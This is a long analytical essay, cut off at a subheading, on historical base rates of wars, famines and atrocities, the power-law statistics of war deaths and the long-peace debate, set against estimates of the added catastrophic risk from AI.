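# The risk of large-scale social catastrophe without new technology, and how it compares with the risk from AI

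## What counts as a social catastrophe, and how a base rate is turned into a risk

Wars, famines, mass killings and the breakdown of states have at times killed tens of millions of people without a new invention to set them off. Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole also worry about artificial intelligence (AI), which has no such record. Comparing the two dangers requires estimating how much danger would remain if AI and every other technology stopped advancing today, and how much AI adds.

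How the risk from AI compares with other risks matters for some policy decisions, such as whether to delay building AI more capable than any human. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers such a delay, which would give researchers more time to make the AI safe but leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that the AI might have reduced. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others, and tends to raise it if not. The other risks include those from future biotechnology and nanotechnology. Assuming no new technology is unrealistic, but it simplifies the comparison and isolates the harm that people can already do to each other.

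### Social catastrophe, baseline risk and added risk

A social catastrophe is mass death or lasting ruin caused mainly by what people, governments or armies do to each other. The definition excludes asteroid strikes, natural pandemics, and disasters that come mainly from a new technology. Most large disasters have more than one cause, so applying the definition requires judging which was the main one. For example, a famine that follows a drought is a social catastrophe if most of the dead would have lived had a government not seized the grain or an army not closed the roads. Historians can disagree about such cases, so any count of social catastrophes depends partly on how they are classified.

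Baseline risk is the chance of catastrophe that would remain if technology stayed as it is today. It includes the risk from existing weapons, such as the nuclear warheads that ÓhÉigeartaigh puts at about 12,500 in 2023 in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research on what could kill everyone. Baseline risk may therefore differ from the historical rate of catastrophe, which comes mostly from centuries without such weapons. It also includes the risk from natural disasters. Large asteroids add little to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that one more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth in the coming century. Natural pandemics are harder to dismiss, at least for disasters well short of extinction.

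Added risk is the chance of catastrophe with a new technology minus the baseline chance without it. It therefore includes more than the risk of machines escaping human control. If AI makes a war more likely, the increase counts toward AI's added risk, even though soldiers do the killing. Any reduction in risk, such as from AI preventing a famine, is subtracted.

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt frames his forecast in a similar way. He estimates from history that there is about a 5% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity within the next 25 years, and he expects AI to add a further 10%. The 5% is only a rough estimate of the social part of the baseline, because it is based on epidemics as well as wars and famines.

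### Three levels of severity

"Catastrophe" needs a size before anyone can attach a probability to it. Three levels will do for the comparison:

- the death of 1% of humanity, which today means about 80 million people;
- the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million;
- existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss of humanity's prospects from which it never recovers.

Other authors set different thresholds. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that "global catastrophic risk" has no universally accepted definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists two cut-offs in use: 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage), and the deaths of 10% of the world's population. At today's population, the second requires about 80 times as many deaths as the first, so two estimates of the odds of a "global catastrophe" may refer to very different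 events.

The result also depends on whose deaths are counted. Steinhardt divides all deaths from an event by the world population at its start. For the Second World War, Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use a central estimate of 73 million dead out of 2.3 billion people then alive, or 3.2%. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, uses battle deaths, which his data put at 16.6 million for the same war, or 0.7%. The largest war on record therefore reaches the 1% level only if deaths outside battle are included. Much of the statistical work on war still uses battle deaths because, as Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, researchers can count military deaths more reliably, although this leaves out civilian deaths and the indirect effects that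 outlast the fighting.

The existential level is defined by lasting damage to humanity's future, not by the number of deaths. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt, while a permanent worldwide tyranny might, even with far fewer deaths. Counting only extinction would therefore be too narrow, but the wider definition is imprecise. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) and finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. One open question is whether it means a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, which is the average value of humanity's possible futures, weighted by their probability.

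### From a yearly rate to a risk over many years

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per year in the historical record. Counting events since 1500, Steinhardt finds base rates of about 2% a year for catastrophes that kill at least 1% of humanity in under a decade, and about 0.2% a year for those that kill 10%. People planning for the future usually want the risk over a longer period, such as a career or a century.

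The conversion takes three steps. Call the yearly chance p. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 - p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 - p)^n. What remains is the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years:

1 - (1 - p)^n

With p at 0.2%, this comes to about 5% over 25 years and 18% over a century. Steinhardt gets 5% by multiplying 0.002 by 25, a shortcut that is accurate only when the product is small. At 2% a year, it gives 50% over 25 years, while the full formula gives 40%. Over a century, the shortcut gives 200%, which is impossible for a probability, and the correct figure is 87%.

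The formula also works in reverse, converting a forecaster's risk for a whole period into a yearly risk. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* does this with forecasts of extinction between 2023 and 2100 from a tournament on existential risk. If R is the risk over those 78 years, the yearly risk is 1 - (1 - R)^(1/78), so a 10% risk by 2100 becomes about 0.135% a year. Because this figure is an average, it suits an ongoing danger such as war better than one that might arrive suddenly with a particular invention.

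An event with a constant yearly chance above zero becomes nearly certain over a long enough period. *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* applies this to nuclear weapons and argues that, unless the risk of nuclear war falls over time, an accident "will happen sooner or later". The arithmetic is correct, but how long it takes depends on the yearly chance. At 0.2% a year, the cumulative chance reaches one half after about 350 years, and at 0.02% after about 3,500.

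All of this holds only if the rate is constant and the years are independent, meaning that a catastrophe or a quiet spell in one year does not change the odds for the next. Lewis Fry Richardson, the meteorologist who pioneered the statistics of war, proposed a model of this kind for the outbreak of wars. Statisticians call such a process stationary because its underlying chances stay fixed, even when the results look uneven.

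Clauset finds that the dates of interstate wars since 1823 fit Richardson's model. But *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds more very short and very long gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 than a constant rate would produce, even for pairs of countries taken separately. The two findings may be compatible, since conflicts can be irregularly timed within each pair of countries and still occur at a roughly constant rate when many pairs are combined.

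If catastrophes cluster, the formula overstates the chance of at least one in a century and understates the chance of several, because the same average number falls into fewer centuries. A rate that changes within the century adds little error to the total, provided its average is right. Getting that average right is harder, because nobody can observe it for the coming century, and a base rate from the past five centuries is a good guide only if the causes of catastrophe still work in much the same way.

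### Why the largest events dominate

A yearly rate belongs to one level of severity. To move between levels, one needs to know how fast the chance falls as events get larger. For wars and several other kinds of disaster, researchers often describe the fall with a power law. The economist Robin Hanson writes it as follows (Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*), with the letter a here in place of his Greek alpha:

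P(S > s) = k s^(-a)

The left side is the chance that an event with severity S greater than some size s occurs within a short period, such as a year. The constant k reflects how common such events are overall, and the tail exponent a determines how quickly the chance falls with size. With a = 0.5, a war ten times as large is about a third as likely (10^(-0.5) ≈ 0.32), and a war a hundred times as large is a tenth as likely. With a = 2, those wars would be one hundredth and one ten-thousandth as likely.

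Unlike most things people measure, a quantity that follows a power law with a small exponent has many small values and a few enormous ones. Clauset imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law but keep their real average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would then be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Wars look rather like this. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, according to Clauset and colleagues, and the Second World War killed about 2,100 times as many.

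The exponent has a large effect on the final risk. Steinhardt's rate falls tenfold between the 1% and the 10% level because his fit implies an exponent of about 1. If the exponent were 0.5 and the rate at the 1% level were still 2% a year, the rate at the 10% level would be 0.63% a year, and the risk over a century would be 47% instead of 18%.

When a is below 1, the largest events account for most of the expected deaths (the chance of each event times its toll, added up). Suppose we sort wars into bands, each covering sizes ten times as large as the band below. Wars in each band are rarer than those in the band below by a factor of 10^a but deadlier by a factor of 10, so expected deaths change by a factor of 10^(1 - a). If a is above 1, that factor is less than one, and small wars account for most of the deaths. If a is exactly 1, every band contributes equally. If a is 0.5, each band contributes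 about 3.2 times as much as the one below it. The table shows this for 100 imaginary wars of more than 10,000 deaths each, with a = 0.5. It leaves out the one war that would exceed 100 million deaths.

| Deaths per war | Number of wars | Total deaths | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 68 | 2 million | 2% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 22 | 7 million | 7% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 7 | 22 million | 22% |
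| 10 million to 100 million | 2 | 68 million | 69% |

The omitted war would outweigh all the others combined. If there were no upper limit on size, the average toll would be infinite, as the physicist Mark Newman shows for every power law with a at or below 1 in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. But Cirillo and Taleb point out that no war can kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite. A short record still gives a poor estimate of that average, because one more very large war would change the estimate a lot.

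Hanson concludes that anyone willing to put effort into preventing small wars should put far more into preventing the largest, which could kill a large fraction of humanity. He cautions that a power law fitted to past events holds only over the range of sizes in the data, and that another curve, such as the lognormal, whose tail eventually falls faster, may fit better. He adds that large wars often begin as small ones that go wrong, so preventing small wars may be the best protection against large ones.

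### Three ways to write the same exponent

Papers on war deaths state the exponent in three different ways. Hanson reports the survival exponent, a, which describes the chance that an event is larger than s. Clauset and Newman report the density exponent, which describes how common events are near a given size. It equals a + 1, because the density is the steepness of the survival curve, and the steepness of s^(-a) falls off as s^(-a - 1). Cirillo and Taleb use the shape parameter from the statistics of extremes, which equals 1/a and so is larger for heavier tails.

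| Source | Figure for wars | Meaning | a | Relative chance of a war ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 0.41 | a | 0.41 | 39% |
| Clauset | 1.53 | a + 1 | 0.53 | 30% |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 1.50 | 1/a | 0.67 | 22% |

The data behind these figures also differ. Clauset uses battle deaths in wars between states since 1823, while Cirillo and Taleb include civilian deaths, civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships over two thousand years. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) finds density exponents between 1.54 and 1.64 in three collections of conflict data, so a is between 0.54 and 0.64. A value of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable round number for an example, though it gives a slightly heavier tail than these estimates.

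The notation is easy to misread because Hanson and Clauset both use the letter alpha, but for quantities that differ by one. As a result, the 1.53 and 1.50 in the table seem to agree closely but describe noticeably different tails. Someone who took Clauset's 1.53 for a itself would think that a is above 1 for wars, when it is below 1, and would wrongly conclude that small wars cause most war deaths.

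## What the record of wars, famines and atrocities shows

The base rates of 2% and 0.2% a year come from a catalogue in Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. He compiled it with a script that read Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. He left out genocides because they often happened during wars whose death tolls already include the victims.

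The script found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China is counted as both a war and a famine, so there are 84 distinct events. Fifty-one of the events happened after 1500, or about one every ten years.

Only 17 events have killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Steinhardt's post counts them as five wars, eight famines and four epidemics. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same post, lists all 17, but with four wars, eight famines and five epidemics.

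| Event | Years | Deaths (millions) | Share of humanity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 | 27.2% | Epidemic |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 | 14.9% | Epidemic |
| An Lushan rebellion, China | 755–763 | 13 | 4.6% | War |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 | 3.1% | War |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 41 | 2.2% | Epidemic |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 | 1.7% | Epidemic |
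| Great Famine, Europe | 1315–1317 | 8 | 1.7% | Famine |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 7 | 1.4% | Famine |
| Chinese famine | 1333–1337 | 6 | 1.3% | Famine |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 | 1.3% | Famine |
| Smallpox, Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 | 1.3% | Epidemic |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 | 1.2% | Famine |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 17 | 1.2% | Famine |
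| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 11 | 1.2% | Famine |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 11 | 1.2% | Famine |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 | 1.1% | War |
| Qin's wars of unification, China | 230–221 BC | 2 | 1.0% | War |

### The rate without epidemics

Eleven of these events began after 1500, which gives the rate of 2% a year. Three were epidemics. Two of those broke out in Mexico during and after the Spanish conquest, so people had a part in them, but disease was the main cause. The other eight events were two world wars and six famines. Eight events in about 520 years is a rate of 1.5% a year, which gives a 79% chance of at least one in a century.

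Some of the six famines may have been natural disasters. However, in *Countdown*, Matthew White (2012), who compiled many of the death tolls quoted in debates about the history of violence, blames the Indian famines of 1769 and 1876 on colonial policy. The 1876 famine was part of a wider one, and India's dead alone would not have reached 1% of humanity. In China, the 1876–1879 famine began with a drought, but was so deadly partly because the state had stopped shipping grain to starving provinces, which it had done in earlier droughts.

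By contrast, *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, treats the Chalisa famine and the Chinese famine of 1906–1907 as natural. The Deccan and Doji bara famines are harder to classify. If only the two famines that White blames on policy count as social, the total is four events, or 0.8% a year and a 54% chance over a century. A range of 0.8% to 1.5% a year is therefore a better estimate for social causes than Steinhardt's 2%.

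The count also depends on Steinhardt's cutoffs. China's famine of 1959–1961 narrowly misses the list, though it resulted from government policy more clearly than any famine on it. The draft puts the death toll at 29 million, just under 1% of humanity, and other estimates range from 18 million to more than 42 million.

The ten-year limit excludes two other large disasters. White puts the Taiping Rebellion at 20 million deaths over 15 years, and the fall of China's Ming dynasty at 25 million over 28 years. If the deaths were spread evenly, each disaster would have killed more than 1% of humanity per decade. Adding these two and the 1959–1961 famine raises the range to 1.3–2.1% a year.

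### Has a social catastrophe ever killed 10% of humanity?

The rate of 0.2% a year for catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity comes from Steinhardt's fitted curve, which has a tail exponent of about 1, rather than from a count of cases. At that rate, about one such catastrophe would be expected since 1500, but none happened.

The list has two such events from before 1500, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian. Both were epidemics. The Plague of Justinian may have been much smaller than listed. What We Owe the Future estimates that it killed between 0.6% and 4.4% of humanity, and finds that Wikipedia's death tolls for the largest natural disasters tend to be almost ten times too high.

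The twelve wars and famines on the list fit the curve poorly. If they followed a curve of that shape, about six would have killed more than 2% of humanity and about one more than 10%. Only two, the An Lushan rebellion and the Second World War, killed more than 2%. The ten-year limit explains part of the gap, because it removes the long wars that killed the most people. Twelve events are also too few to establish a separate curve. But apart from the two great plagues, no event on the list of 17 killed anywhere near 10% of humanity.

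No social catastrophe seems to have killed 10% of humanity within a decade, on middle estimates. The Second World War killed about 3% and the An Lushan rebellion about 5%. Some slower disasters may have reached 10%. *Human brutality timeline* (2011) quotes a New York Times article that uses White's figures to estimate that Genghis Khan's conquests killed about 11% of humanity. Those conquests took two decades, so they killed about 5% per decade on average. The highest estimates for the wars of the Three Kingdoms, which divided China in the third century, reach about 19%, but over several decades.

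Under a statistical rule called the rule of three, an event that has not occurred in N years probably has a yearly rate below 3/N, because at that rate the chance of seeing no event in N years would be about 5%. No social catastrophe has killed 10% of humanity within a decade in the past 2,000 years, so the yearly rate is probably below 0.15%. Counting slower disasters gives one or two cases in that period, or 0.05% to 0.1% a year. The chance over a century would then be 5% to 10%, compared with 18% from Steinhardt's curve.

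These rates come mostly from centuries before nuclear weapons, which could make the present rate higher.

### Deaths by century

The number of events is a poor guide to how many people died in total. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated death rates in GiveWell's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?*, which he later revised for Cold Takes as *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*. He took the 100 deadliest wars and atrocities from White's book, spread each death toll evenly over the years of the event, and calculated the deaths per 100,000 people per year in each century.

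The table gives his results for the 1st and 8th centuries and for every century from the 13th on. In the other centuries back to the 5th century BC, the rate was between 2 and 19. The last column gives the rate without the largest event.

| Century | Deaths per 100,000 people a year | Largest event (share of the century's deaths) | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35 | Fall of China's Xin dynasty (94%) | 2 |
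| 8th | 38 | An Lushan rebellion (90%) | 4 |
| 13th | 98 | Genghis Khan (90%) | 10 |
| 14th | 55 | Timur (56%) | 24 |
| 15th | 21 | Timur (29%) | 15 |
| 16th | 30 | Atlantic slave trade (30%) | 21 |
| 17th | 105 | Fall of the Ming dynasty (48%) | 55 |
| 18th | 33 | Famines in British India (34%) | 22 |
| 19th | 45 | Taiping Rebellion (36%) | 29 |
| 20th | 81 | Second World War (33%) | 54 |

At a death rate of 100 per 100,000 a year, the deaths over a century are equivalent to 10% of the people alive at any one time. The rate was about that high in the 13th and 17th centuries, and not much lower in the 20th.

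In most of the worst centuries, one or two events account for much of the death toll. Without Genghis Khan, the 13th century would have been less deadly than the 15th. In the 20th century, the two world wars and the rule of Stalin and Mao killed about 140 million people. Averaged over the century, that is about 50 deaths per 100,000 people a year, which Karnofsky compares with homicide rates in the most violent countries today. People living between such disasters would have had little sign of how bad their century had been or would become.

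Karnofsky's totals include the famines under Stalin and Mao, which many people would not call violence. The economist David Roodman questioned their inclusion in a comment on the GiveWell essay, but they belong in a count of social catastrophes because government policy was their main cause. Another reader objected that the boundaries between centuries are arbitrary, since a century running from 1850 to 1950 would separate the world wars from the deaths under Mao. Karnofsky then plotted every 100-year period since 1500, with start dates one year apart, and found much the same pattern.

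### Missing events

The historical record is less complete for earlier periods. Of the 17 events on the list, six date from the 1,700 years before 1500 and eleven from the 500 years since. The six earlier events all happened in China, Europe or the Mediterranean region, where written records are relatively good. The list includes five famines in India from 1630 onward, counting one that also struck China, but none before then. India is unlikely to have gone so long without a great famine, so earlier ones are probably missing.

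Steinhardt suspects the same problem in the larger catalogue. The recorded rate rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every type of event, including famines, which better farming should have made rarer. He also finds many more catastrophes between 1850 and 1950 than before, and attributes this to better records. For 1500 to 1900, he ran two statistical tests and could not reject a constant rate, but this is weak evidence that the rate was constant.

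Karnofsky accepts that the early centuries are undercounted, but doubts that the missing events were very large. In each century, the toll drops steeply after the top one to three events, so he expects any missing deaths came from many smaller wars. This is plausible for China and Rome, where a disaster on the scale of the Xin collapse would have been hard to overlook, but less convincing for regions with few written records. White's list also favours recent centuries because he ranks events by the number of deaths. An early war could have killed the same share of humanity as a modern one but too few people to make the top 100.

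### Tax records and borrowed figures

The main evidence for the death toll of the An Lushan rebellion is the Chinese census, which recorded 52.9 million people in 755 and 16.9 million in 764. Steven Pinker used the difference of 36 million in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, his book arguing that violence has declined, although he noted that the figure was controversial.

The census was a tax register, however, and the rebellion had damaged the government's ability to keep it. Several northern provinces, with about a quarter of the empire's people, no longer paid taxes to the court. A missing taxpayer could have fled, or could have been living where no official came to count. White's later figure of 13 million is a guess. He allowed that the population might really have fallen by about 26 million, then halved that number to be conservative.

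If the rebellion killed 36 million people, it killed 13% of humanity in eight years and would be the only fast social catastrophe to kill more than 10%. Karnofsky's rate for the 8th century would rise from 38 to about 97, roughly the same as his rate for the 13th century.

The 19% estimate for the Three Kingdoms wars has the same weakness, because it treats people missing from the registers as dead. Modern estimates put China's population at about 65 million in AD 156 and 38 million in 280. Even that drop, about 11% of humanity, took more than a century, and some of it may reflect fewer births. The rates in Karnofsky's table imply that White himself put the death toll of these wars at only a little over 1% of humanity.

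Estimates of the death toll from the Mongol conquests differ by a factor of ten. White attributes 40 million deaths to Genghis Khan. Karnofsky cites two lower estimates, one of 11 to 15 million and one of 4 million by the political scientist Rudolph Rummel. Using the estimate of 11 to 15 million, the rate for the 13th century would fall from 98 to about 40, half the rate for the 20th century.

The evidence for the figure for Timur, the Central Asian conqueror also known as Tamerlane, is even weaker. Book and Sword's *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology* traces White's 17 million to the median of eight published estimates. Seven came from newspaper articles and the eighth from a clergyman's book about the Lost Tribes of Israel, and none of these sources explained where its number came from.

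Taking the median helps when errors are independent and as likely to be low as high. Neither condition holds here, because writers copy one another and because an estimate can be too high by any amount but can't fall below zero. Book and Sword concludes that almost all such figures from before the 19th century are better evidence about other modern figures than about the past. If that is right, more than half of the 14th century's rate in Karnofsky's table has no real evidence behind it.

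Estimates of world population are another source of error. Steinhardt divides the 13 million deaths in the An Lushan rebellion by a world population of 282 million and gets 4.6%. Karnofsky's rate implies a population of about 380 million, which would make the share 3.4%, while the New York Times article gives about 6%. The highest share is almost twice the lowest, even though all three rest on White's estimates.

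### What counts as one event

White's ten deadliest events include a war that lasted seven years and a slave trade that lasted 1,200 years, so the last column of the table below shows each death toll divided by the length of the event.

| Event | Years | Deaths (millions) | Average per decade (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 65 | 65, all within one decade |
| Genghis Khan | 1206–1227 | 40 | 18 |
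| Mao Zedong | 1949–1975 | 40 | 15 |
| Famines in British India | 1769, 1876, 1896, 1943 | 27 | Four separate famines |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty | 1635–1662 | 25 | 9 |
| Taiping Rebellion | 1850–1864 | 20 | 13 |
| Stalin | 1928–1953 | 20 | 8 |
| Mideast slave trade | about 700–1900 | 19 | 0.2 |
| Timur | 1370–1405 | 17 | 5 |
| Atlantic slave trade | 1452–1807 | 16 | 0.4 |

The ranking of atrocities depends on how events are grouped. *Ranking Historic Atrocities* (2016) objects to treating the fall of Rome as a single event, because it stretched over two centuries and is hard to separate from the rest of Rome's violent history. The essay also points out that the list has separate entries for Stalin and Mao, whereas a single entry for communist governments would total nearly 100 million deaths by one estimate and rank above the Second World War.

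Rates over time are less affected by this problem. Karnofsky's method assigns deaths to years, so it makes little difference whether the British Indian famines are one entry or four. But it can obscure when most of the deaths in an event occurred. For example, it spreads the 40 million deaths under Mao evenly over 27 years, although the famine of 1959–1961 caused most of them. Steinhardt's ten-year limit separates slow disasters from sudden ones, but it also excludes the Taiping Rebellion.

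### Which conclusions hold up

The rate at the 1% level is uncertain by about a factor of two. Many of the events since 1500 only just pass the threshold. If the true tolls were a fifth lower than Steinhardt's, the First World War and four of the six famines would fall below it, leaving three events and a rate of 0.6% a year. White's list of the next deadliest events gives a toll of 15 million for the First World War, which would put that war below 1%. Including the long Chinese wars, however, raises the rate to about 2% a year. A reasonable central figure for social causes is 1% a year, which means a 63% chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century.

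For social catastrophes at the 10% level, the record supports a rate below 0.2% a year, but is not enough to determine how far below. The conclusion that no catastrophe of this size has taken place within a single decade depends on rejecting the census figure for the An Lushan rebellion. There are good reasons to reject it, and even if it were right, one case in 2,000 years would be a rate of only 0.05% a year.

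Nobody can say with confidence which century was the worst. The 20th has the best records, and its rate of 81 is unlikely to be far wrong. The 13th century's rate would be well below that if the lower estimates of the Mongol death toll are right, and the 17th's would fall to about 80 if the Ming toll were half as large. Because these earlier tolls are so uncertain, there is no clear trend between the 13th and 20th centuries. *Variance of the annual conflict and epidemic/pandemic deaths* finds a slight decline in the share of humanity killed in conflicts from 1400 to 2000, but time explains only about 8% of the variation in the logarithm of that share, and a different correction for missing wars might reverse the trend.

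It is more certain that deaths are concentrated in a few events, at least for modern times. The Second World War and Mao's rule account for more than half of the 20th century's total, and historians know a great deal about that century's smaller wars. In the early centuries, a single disaster may dominate because the smaller ones left no record.

Very deadly famines and wars also became rarer after the middle of the 20th century. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars that killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the century, and only one of each in the second half (China's famine of 1959–1961 and the Korean War). Missing records cannot explain the drop, because the later decades are better documented. Steinhardt finds it plausible that better food production and storage reduced famines, and thinks that American dominance probably reduced wars. But the worst events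 are so rare that several decades without one could also be luck.

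## How often very large wars occur, and whether the rate has fallen

No world war has broken out since 1945, and no great powers (the states with the strongest armed forces) have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Historians call this period the long peace, although civil wars, wars of independence and wars between smaller states continued throughout it. Rates taken from earlier history overstate today's danger if the causes of large wars have weakened since the mid-twentieth century, but they still hold if the great powers have simply been lucky.

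### Richardson's model of war

Lewis Fry Richardson studied the wars between 1820 and 1945 and concluded that wars begin at random at a constant yearly rate, and that their sizes follow a power law.

Together these claims make up a model that can generate artificial histories. For each year, the model randomly determines whether a war begins and, if one does, draws its size from the power law. The model is stationary, meaning its probabilities don't change over time, so any calm or violent period it produces is due to chance. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) quotes Richardson's suggestion that the ups and downs of real history "might be merely random" too.

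Clauset tested both claims on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The data come from the Correlates of War project, whose lists most political scientists use. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the longest gap was 18 years.

To judge the fit, Clauset measured how far the real wars departed from the fitted model. He then generated many data sets from the model and counted how many departed from it at least as much. For the sizes of wars, 78% did, so the real data look typical of a power law. For the timing, 13% did. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* rejects a model when this figure is 10% or less, so random timing narrowly passes by that rule.

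The power law holds only for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its density exponent of 1.53 (a tail exponent of 0.53) is close to the 1.5 that Richardson found with far less data.

The fitted curve also gives the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million. That is about 2,356 times the threshold of 7,061, and 2,356^(-0.53) is about 0.016, so each war above the threshold has about a 1.6% chance of growing that large. With 51 wars above the threshold in 181 years, the model implies an average of 0.46 wars of this size per century, and a 37% chance of at least one in a century.

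Clauset's own figure is 43%. He averages over many fitted curves because the exponent is uncertain, and a slightly heavier tail raises the risk by more than a slightly lighter tail lowers it.

A war of that size would kill a smaller share of humanity now than in 1939. The same number of battle deaths would be about 0.2% of the people alive today, and the Second World War's full toll of about 73 million, including civilians, would be 0.9%. The 43% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a war kills 1% of humanity.

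### Could the long peace be luck?

Clauset's simulation of the long peace works as follows:

1. He keeps the years in which the 95 wars actually began.
2. He gives each war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. The same size can come up more than once. This breaks any link between a war's date and its size.
3. He counts the large wars, meaning those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. About a quarter of the real wars were that large.
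4. He repeats the procedure many times and checks how many of the artificial histories contain a calm like the one after 1939, with five or fewer large wars in 64 years.

About 62% of the histories contain a calm of this kind, so one is an ordinary result of a process that never changes. A violent stretch like the one that contained the world wars, with ten or more large wars in 27 years, is less common but still appears in about 11% of the histories.

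| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

On these figures, the years after 1939 were far calmer than the quarter-century before them but only slightly calmer than most of the nineteenth century. The evidence of a change looks strong mainly when the comparison starts in 1914.

The 62% is the chance that such a calm turns up somewhere in the 181 years, which is higher than the chance that it falls in the last 64. If the 24 large wars had been spread at random across the whole period, the chance of five or fewer after 1939 would be about 10%. The 62% is the better figure for people who noticed the calm first and then looked for an explanation. Someone with an independent reason to expect a break around then, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, could justify using the 10%.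 Both figures are above 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting chance as an explanation.

Clauset then extended the simulation into the future, giving each year the historical chance of a new war, and compared the results with a world in which the calm continued at one large war every 12.8 years. It took about another century for 95% of the simulated histories to contain more large wars than the calm world. Even if no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less.

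That result reflects the weakness of the test as much as any fact about war. If the risk had fallen by a third in 1945, nobody could tell yet from the number of large wars. Clauset accepts this, and rules out a dramatic change in how wars arise but not a moderate one.

He also finds it hard to explain why wars between states kept starting at about the same rate from 1823 to 2003, even though population, trade, weapons and the number of states all changed enormously. One possibility he raises is that two trends cancelled out, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the constant global rate could hide a fall in the risk of war among the great powers.

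### Studies that find a break around 1950

Other researchers have searched the record directly for a change. A change-point method splits a series at different dates and finds the split that most improves the fit. Since extra splits always improve the fit a little, the method applies a penalty for each one and keeps only those that improve the fit by more than the penalty.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied such a method to the same list of 95 interstate wars. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, not just the largest, and found 1950 to be the most likely date of a change for the better. The date is uncertain, since an earlier analysis by Hjort, using the same list but different assumptions, pointed to 1965.

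Fagan and colleagues allowed for any number of changes and added civil wars. They first tested whether existing methods could handle data dominated by a few enormous wars. The 2019 version of their paper, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, describes a trial with 600 artificial wars and a single change in the exponent halfway through. Most methods did not find exactly one change, and some reported more than ten. The method they chose compares whole distributions without assuming their shape, and gives extra weight to the largest wars.

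In data on real wars, it found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The published version gives broader periods instead of these dates. The changes around 1910 and 1950 fall on either side of the world wars. They are consistent with a lasting peace that began after 1950, but equally consistent with one exceptionally violent period between two more ordinary ones.

Two papers from 2026 add little independent evidence. *Pi-Change* (2026) presents a method that starts from a guess about when the changes occurred. Given 1914 and 1939 as guesses, it splits the record in a way that supports the long peace, but a method that starts from the dates of the world wars is likely to find a change near them. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to date the change more precisely by combining battle deaths with how often the word "anti-war" appeared in print. This works only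 if attitudes and battle deaths changed at the same time, which the paper treats as a strong assumption.

### Why similar data give different answers

The main studies differ in the wars they include and in what they measure.

| Study | Wars | Deaths counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 between states, 1823–2003 | Absolute | No detectable change |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 between states, 1816–2007 | Absolute | Change most likely in 1950 |
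| Fagan and colleagues | Interstate and civil, two lists | Absolute and per person | Several changes, including around 1950 |
| Van Weezel | 570 interstate and civil, 1816–2007 | Absolute and per person | Likely decline from 1947, per person only |
| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional, 1800–2011 | Absolute and per person | Likely decline after 1950 |

#### All wars or only the largest

Clauset's test of the long peace uses only the deadliest quarter of wars, and just five of those began after 1939. Nygård and colleagues use all 95 wars. The extra data make a change easier to detect, but most of them come from small and medium-sized wars. A finding that typical wars became less deadly after 1950 is evidence about world wars only if small and large wars have the same causes. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because in Clauset's fit, wars with fewer than 7,061 battle deaths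 do not follow the same curve as larger ones.

#### Absolute deaths or deaths per person

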